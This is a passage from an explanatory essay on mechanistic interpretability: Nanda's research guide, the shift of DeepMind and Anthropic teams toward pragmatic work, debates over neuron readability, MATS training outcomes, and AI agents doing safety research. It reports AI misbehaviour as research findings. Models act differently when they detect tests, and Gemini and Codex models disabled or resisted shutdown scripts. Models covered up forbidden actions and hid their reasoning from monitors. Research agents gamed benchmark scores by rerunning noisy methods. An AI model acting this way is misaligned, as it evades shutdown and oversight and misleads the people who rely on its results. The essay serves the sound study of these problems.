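The December 2025 post turns the guide's recommendations into a procedure. A researcher starts with what the DeepMind team calls a North Star, a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from acting differently when they notice they are being tested. Since future models aren't available, the researcher picks a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and where success would be real evidence of progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first (prompting, reading the chain of thought,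 steering and probing) and develop something more complicated only if these fail.

The main example comes from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When the team subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The vector might itself contain something related to misbehaviour, and so cause the misbehaviour it appears to reveal. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they say researchers need to check for it.

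In another example, the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's chain of thought suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the team never examined its internals. The explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

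Researchers can still explore without a proxy task, but only for a limited time. The DeepMind team aims for two weeks, after which the researcher has to find a task that confirms the insight, even if it is only correctly predicting what an intervention will do. A researcher who wants to continue without such a task should set a new time limit, and should extend only once.

The post sets a higher standard than the guide for research on model organisms and on tiny models such as GPT-2 Small, because these models may have quirks that don't generalise to frontier models. They are still fine for practice, but Nanda now wants a better reason for using them, which matters to newcomers who reach Stage 3. The DeepMind team has also widened its scope to include work that either uses model internals or aims at understanding, where it used to require both.

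### The critics

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised the most detailed objection in the comments. He thinks that choosing work by its expected impact, and wanting that impact within ten years, steers people away from important science. He argues that it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change" for the greatest breakthroughs before they happen. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before inventing them.

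The post addresses this. It says that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should do it, though members of the authors' team disagree about how much of it to do. But the authors think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should probably be more pragmatic. They add that a time limit can just be a point at which to decide whether to continue.

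Rohin Shah of DeepMind answered Ngo more directly, saying that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. Ngo clarified that his harshest remarks were about other parts of AI safety, which he considered less principled than pragmatic interpretability. He still worried that pragmatic interpretability would give up science for engineering, and might mostly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Shah replied that what Ngo called "engineering" included a lot of what most people would call science.

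Neither side has the data to settle this. Newton and Darwin are famous because their curiosity led to discoveries, and we don't know how many equally curious people found nothing. The DeepMind team believes there is too much curiosity-driven work, but this is an impression, and they admit it is hard to tell. Their main example also slightly supports Ngo, because the work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking an insight at the end, but not very helpful along the way. They respond that his group has unusually good taste and early access to new models, so most readers shouldn't copy its approach.

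*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on a personal blog, objects to judging interpretability by metrics. It describes pragmatic interpretability as a hybrid that keeps the field's tools, such as probes and SAEs, but counts a project as successful if a chosen metric improves. The metric can improve without anyone understanding the model better. Tools that describe a model's activations in words are especially risky because they can describe thoughts the model never had. The essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

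*A Pragmatic Vision* partly answers this. It warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write "I should lie now", and asks researchers to keep looking for such gaps. It also argues that a proxy task, such as finding a hidden goal, can test understanding. This is right in principle but hard in practice, because people in the auditing game could find the goal largely by searching documents. Still, the essay draws too sharp a choice between understanding and metrics. The SAE results were useful because researchers who thought they were gaining understanding checked it against a metric.

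Some people thought the change of direction was overdue. One commenter, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in AI safety, thanked Nanda for pivoting openly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

### Anthropic changes its priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had mainly worked on a long-term plan to fully understand neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had moved substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

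This brings two of the most prominent teams close to the guide's position, but Lindsey gives somewhat different reasons. Nanda lost confidence in the old goal and was impressed by how much he could learn from a chain of thought, whereas Lindsey worries that the chain of thought is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what they were "thinking" at the time. If the chain of thought keeps becoming less informative, reading it will still be a sensible first step, but researchers will more often need to study the internals too. Anthropic's team also still does basic science on how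 models think and generalise.

One of its newer tools is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which appeared in July 2026, ten months after the guide. It shows which concepts a model is representing at an intermediate layer, including reasoning steps that the model never writes down. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many tokens to get one matrix per layer, which translates activations into words the model is disposed to use. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some tokens add a lot of noise to the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a matrix for each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor results. In their tests, it found intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than the original.

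### Are neurons readable after all?

The strongest challenge to Nanda's pessimism came from Goodfire, an interpretability company the guide lists as a possible employer. In autumn 2026, its researchers argued that the neurons in a model's MLP layers are much easier to understand than most of the field believes. The field had turned to SAEs because some neurons responded to seemingly unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If researchers largely misread such neurons, they spent years developing SAEs as substitutes for neurons they could have studied directly.

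Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it was. He helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, and now thinks he and Chris Olah misinterpreted that circuit. In his account, a neuron usually starts with one function and adds related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which looks unrelated unless you know the history. He also retrained InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work, keeping its size and training data but adding later improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version.

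Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's strongly positive or strongly negative activations) have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% aren't yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls the new audits preliminary and says the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single function.

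*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic evidence from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given only that description, a second model distinguished passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a stricter test of the descriptions, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

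The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is often easy to rule out. The 73% figure is better evidence, since the model itself has to use the predictions. But the results are mainly about strong activations, and Nanda's long tail may be in the weak ones. A 2.9% increase in average error could hide serious failures on a few unusual inputs. Qwen3-32B also has over a million neurons, so 2–4% is tens of thousands. Knowing what each neuron does is only the start of explaining how they work together. Goodfire's work makes the failures of SAEs much weaker evidence that models are unreadable, but it doesn't show that anyone can reverse-engineer a whole model.

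The claims are still disputed. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire.

Researchers outside the company have also started to apply Nanda's test of usefulness to neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used neurons chosen partly by their J-lens readouts to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAEs had done worse than linear probes. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in modified models. Unlike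 a probe, a neuron needs no labelled data or extra training, so it may be most useful for the kind of open-ended search in which Nanda still recommends SAEs.

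## Does the route work, and what influence has the guide had?

The last part of the guide is about finding people to learn from and funding for research. Nanda tells newcomers to make finding a mentor a major priority. When he began supervising people, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made.

### Mentors and cold emails

A mentor can supply a research idea, so the beginner doesn't yet need research taste, the skill that takes longest to learn. Mentors also know which papers matter, suggest the next experiment, and find flaws that the student is too close to see. Nanda says that pressing people to drop a failing project is one of the most valuable things he does. A supervisor who already has research taste can do all this in little time. A mentor can also vouch for the student later. Nanda thinks most references are useless because the custom, especially in the United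 States, is to "basically lie" in them, so employers rely on people they already trust. But he warns that many mentors aren't great researchers, or have taste that doesn't suit interpretability.

Nanda recommends that people looking for a mentor write to a paper's first author instead of the senior academic listed last. They tend to write to the most famous researcher they can think of, which he calls a bad plan, and he answers such requests himself by telling people to apply to MATS. Someone who joined his team six months ago is more likely than he is to have free time, and can still teach a newcomer a lot.

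The first email should ask for something small, such as a conversation about the paper. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he often replies to emails he can answer within a minute, but has a high bar for the rest. He wants a prominently placed, specific question, the most impressive facts about the sender near the top, key phrases in bold, and a link to a longer document with details. He would rather people boast than leave him to guess. He is more interested in contributions to a useful software library than in membership of a particular lab, and a good question about someone's research can also show competence.

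### What employers want, and whether to do a PhD

Nanda says hiring managers have to decide with very little information, since every applicant tries to look like a perfect fit, so they want evidence that is hard to fake. He says the best evidence is public research that the applicant carried through from start to finish, whether in a prestigious PhD programme or alone. Managers also look for applicants who are sceptical of their own results, understand the field's concepts, and are productive, though productivity is very hard to judge in an interview.

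Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons Nanda's team turns down people who otherwise seem promising. The guide's three stages barely train the skill he means, which is working in a large, complex codebase. His only suggestions are to work on bigger codebases and to program alongside more experienced people.

Nanda admits he is biased about PhDs, since he doesn't have one and thinks his career would have gone much worse if he had tried to get one. He says a PhD student can spend years on a niche question that no company would fund, and gets practice in setting a research agenda. But he also says a PhD takes four to six years that could have gone into direct experience, pays badly, and rewards publishing in ways that discourage candour about a paper's limitations. He thinks the choice of supervisor or manager matters more than the choice between academia and industry. He advises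 applicants to talk privately to a supervisor's current students, and to prefer a supervisor who has time for them to a famous one. He advises PhD students to look at their alternatives at least every six months and be willing to leave.

The advice about supervisors seems sound whatever one thinks of PhDs. Nanda's own career is weaker evidence for skipping a PhD. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined the field when it was exciting but tiny, and that people in such a field can quickly become some of its most experienced, for reasons that have little to do with how good they are. Hundreds of people now work in mechanistic interpretability, so a newcomer without a PhD can't count on the same luck.

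### The record of Nanda's own students

The closest thing to a test of the route is the group Nanda supervises through MATS. In the round that opened in summer 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then sent him a write-up. About 32 entered a paid five-week online exploration phase. They spent three weeks preparing part-time, including projects of a few days each, and two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. About eight went on to 12 weeks of research in Berkeley, where each pair wrote a paper and met Nanda for 90 minutes a week. The next round had the same two phases and numbers of places, as Ha (2025) announced in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*.

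By August 2025, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. He also reported 15 papers at top conferences. Seven of his former scholars did interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two led teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. In one cohort, five of the eight scholars had started with minimal mechanistic interpretability experience, and he said they were doing fantastically.

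These results make it plausible that capable people can learn to do publishable interpretability research in months. They provide much less evidence about the guide. Nanda published the figures before the guide came out, so none of those scholars had learned from it. Their training resembled the guide's stages, but they also had pay, a partner and Nanda's attention, which someone working through the guide alone does not have.

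Selection is an even bigger problem. Nanda chooses people for the research phase largely by how well they did in the sprint, so they have already shown that they can produce good research in two weeks. Many of them might have written a good paper under another supervisor, or with none. "Minimal experience" refers only to interpretability, so a scholar new to the field may still be an excellent programmer or scientist. Nanda's past scholars include professors and startup founders.

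A fairer test would compare the people who just made the cut with those who just missed it, since the two groups should be about equally able. With eight places a round, it would take years to gather enough people, and the comparison would measure the effect of the research phase, not of the guide. Nanda's reports about people who missed the cut are encouraging but incomplete. In one round, five of them found other mentors at MATS, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. The median participant rated the exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, but participants can only guess how valuable the alternative would have been.

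There seems to be no better evidence for MATS as a whole. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but doesn't say how many would be there anyway. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay collected more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships and asked others to estimate how many would have entered the field without one. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains about the lack of such estimates and found no sign that anyone had tried to make the one Clay asked for.

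Surveys give a rough answer. In an early MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. When MATS asked scholars from the winter of 2023–24 what they might have done instead, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, the most common answer, and 13% said such research with a mentor. So at least some of them were already on their way into the field. The 2025 MATS survey had 123 respondents, but MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. There seems to be no controlled study of ARENA's tutorials either.

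### Who has used the guide?

There is little public evidence of the guide's influence. Votes and page views would show only that people opened it, and its use in other programmes or reading lists is hard to trace. The best evidence that it changed anyone's plans is a comment from the graduate who asked about a "stage 0". After Nanda replied, the graduate wrote that they had kept reading articles about what to do instead of doing anything, and thanked him for shifting their perspective towards action.

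At least one learner has documented following the guide. In notes titled *Neel Nanda's tutorial*, the learner describes coding a simple transformer with a template that Nanda provides, and finding Anthropic's mathematical framework for transformers too complicated for now. The notes end in Stage 1, with the list of essential techniques. The learner may have given up there or just stopped taking notes.

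Other people enter the field without the guide. *On Learning Mechanistic Interpretability* describes starting from a podcast interview with Chris Olah, then alternating between the same Anthropic paper and ARENA's exercises. This is close to what Nanda recommends, so it would be hard to credit the guide even when someone's route matches it. The forum question *How did you get started in mechanistic interpretability?* reports no single agreed route into the field.

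Nanda's wider influence is much easier to see than the guide's. He has trained people who now lead teams, and newcomers learn with his software and videos. One commenter on the guide had been studying the field since finding one of the videos. Nanda also gave much of the guide's advice on cold emails and language models in the 80,000 Hours interview, so even someone who follows that advice closely may never have read the guide. The guide is probably best seen as a convenient written version of what Nanda was already teaching, with an unknown effect of its own.

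### Can AI agents do the research instead?

In September 2025, Nanda thought language models often beat novices but struggled to beat experts. By late 2026, agents could outperform experienced people at some research tasks, mainly those where they could use a score to measure their progress.

A good example is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published in August 2026. They chose ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and set five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on each for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, saw the model's scores on several safety benchmarks, and tried again. The agents could read each other's results. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents never saw.

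For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also found that agents that started from a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to contribute ideas.

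Agents can also be good at deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing models and human experts needed to reach the same score on eight fixed research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, though the size of the lead is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Choosing the next experiment is one of the skills that Nanda says people learn from feedback over weeks, so skills that people learn slowly aren't necessarily safe from automation.

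Models do worse at judging which problems deserve attention. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the researchers' verdict 60% of the time (plus or minus about ten percentage points), compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

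Before they discussed the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues reached the human figure of 77% by keeping only judgements that people held strongly after a discussion, and pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The models therefore had trouble with fairly clear cases. The low initial agreement is also a problem for Nanda's advice to learn taste by predicting a mentor's opinions, because a student may learn one mentor's preferences, which another good researcher would dispute.

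In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The proposals matched the fields' general directions but rarely their concrete approaches. This measure penalises good ideas that nobody else had, and Nanda's warnings about fads are a reason not to treat a field's choices as correct. However, experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also rated the AI proposals lower than the human ones, especially on their chance of success, and the AI proposals unlike any human paper did worst.

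### Should newcomers still learn coding first?

Nanda puts coding and running experiments first because they give fast feedback, which still holds when an agent writes most of the code. People develop judgement by trying many ideas and seeing how they turn out, and an agent lets them try more. But they still need to understand what the agent did. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score from random noise. Someone who has never run a noisy experiment could easily mistake a lucky run for progress.

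Stopping at those skills has become riskier. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour, while they paid their human researchers $150. The agents also built on published papers, as Nanda tells beginners to do. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the approach of a single earlier paper, and for jailbreaks they edited the refusal direction, the subject of one of the guide's starter projects. Such a project is still good practice, but on its own it will impress employers less than it did in 2025.

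MATS's selection data give only limited evidence that either skill matters. MATS's analysis *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that a coding test modestly predicted which applicants mentors wanted, but in an earlier cohort it hadn't predicted how mentors rated people's work in the programme. Most people admitted could presumably already code well enough, so this doesn't show that beginners can neglect coding.

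A test of research taste did about as well at predicting mentors' choices. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the test's top tier and 12% of those in the bottom tier. But 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI scored as well on average as the top tier. If AI can produce convincing answers to a taste test, it can also help a weak researcher produce a convincing blog post, which makes public work a less reliable credential. Employers may have to ask candidates to explain their decisions in person.

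It is still unclear how much agents will take over interpretability research. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that people can already measure, as the title of the paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, makes clear. Those conclusions don't cover exploring a strange behaviour that has no benchmark. But researchers following the pragmatic approach are meant to turn their questions into measurable tasks, which also makes the work easier to hand to an agent. Newcomers may then be most useful in designing those tasks and noticing when a good score is misleading.

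We also don't know whether people who delegate their coding learn research taste faster, because they see more results, or slower, because they miss the details. It seemed to Nanda in 2025 that his scholars had improved strikingly within about six months, and he attributed a good share of the improvement to better language models. At that time the models mostly helped people write code, and he had no comparison group here either.
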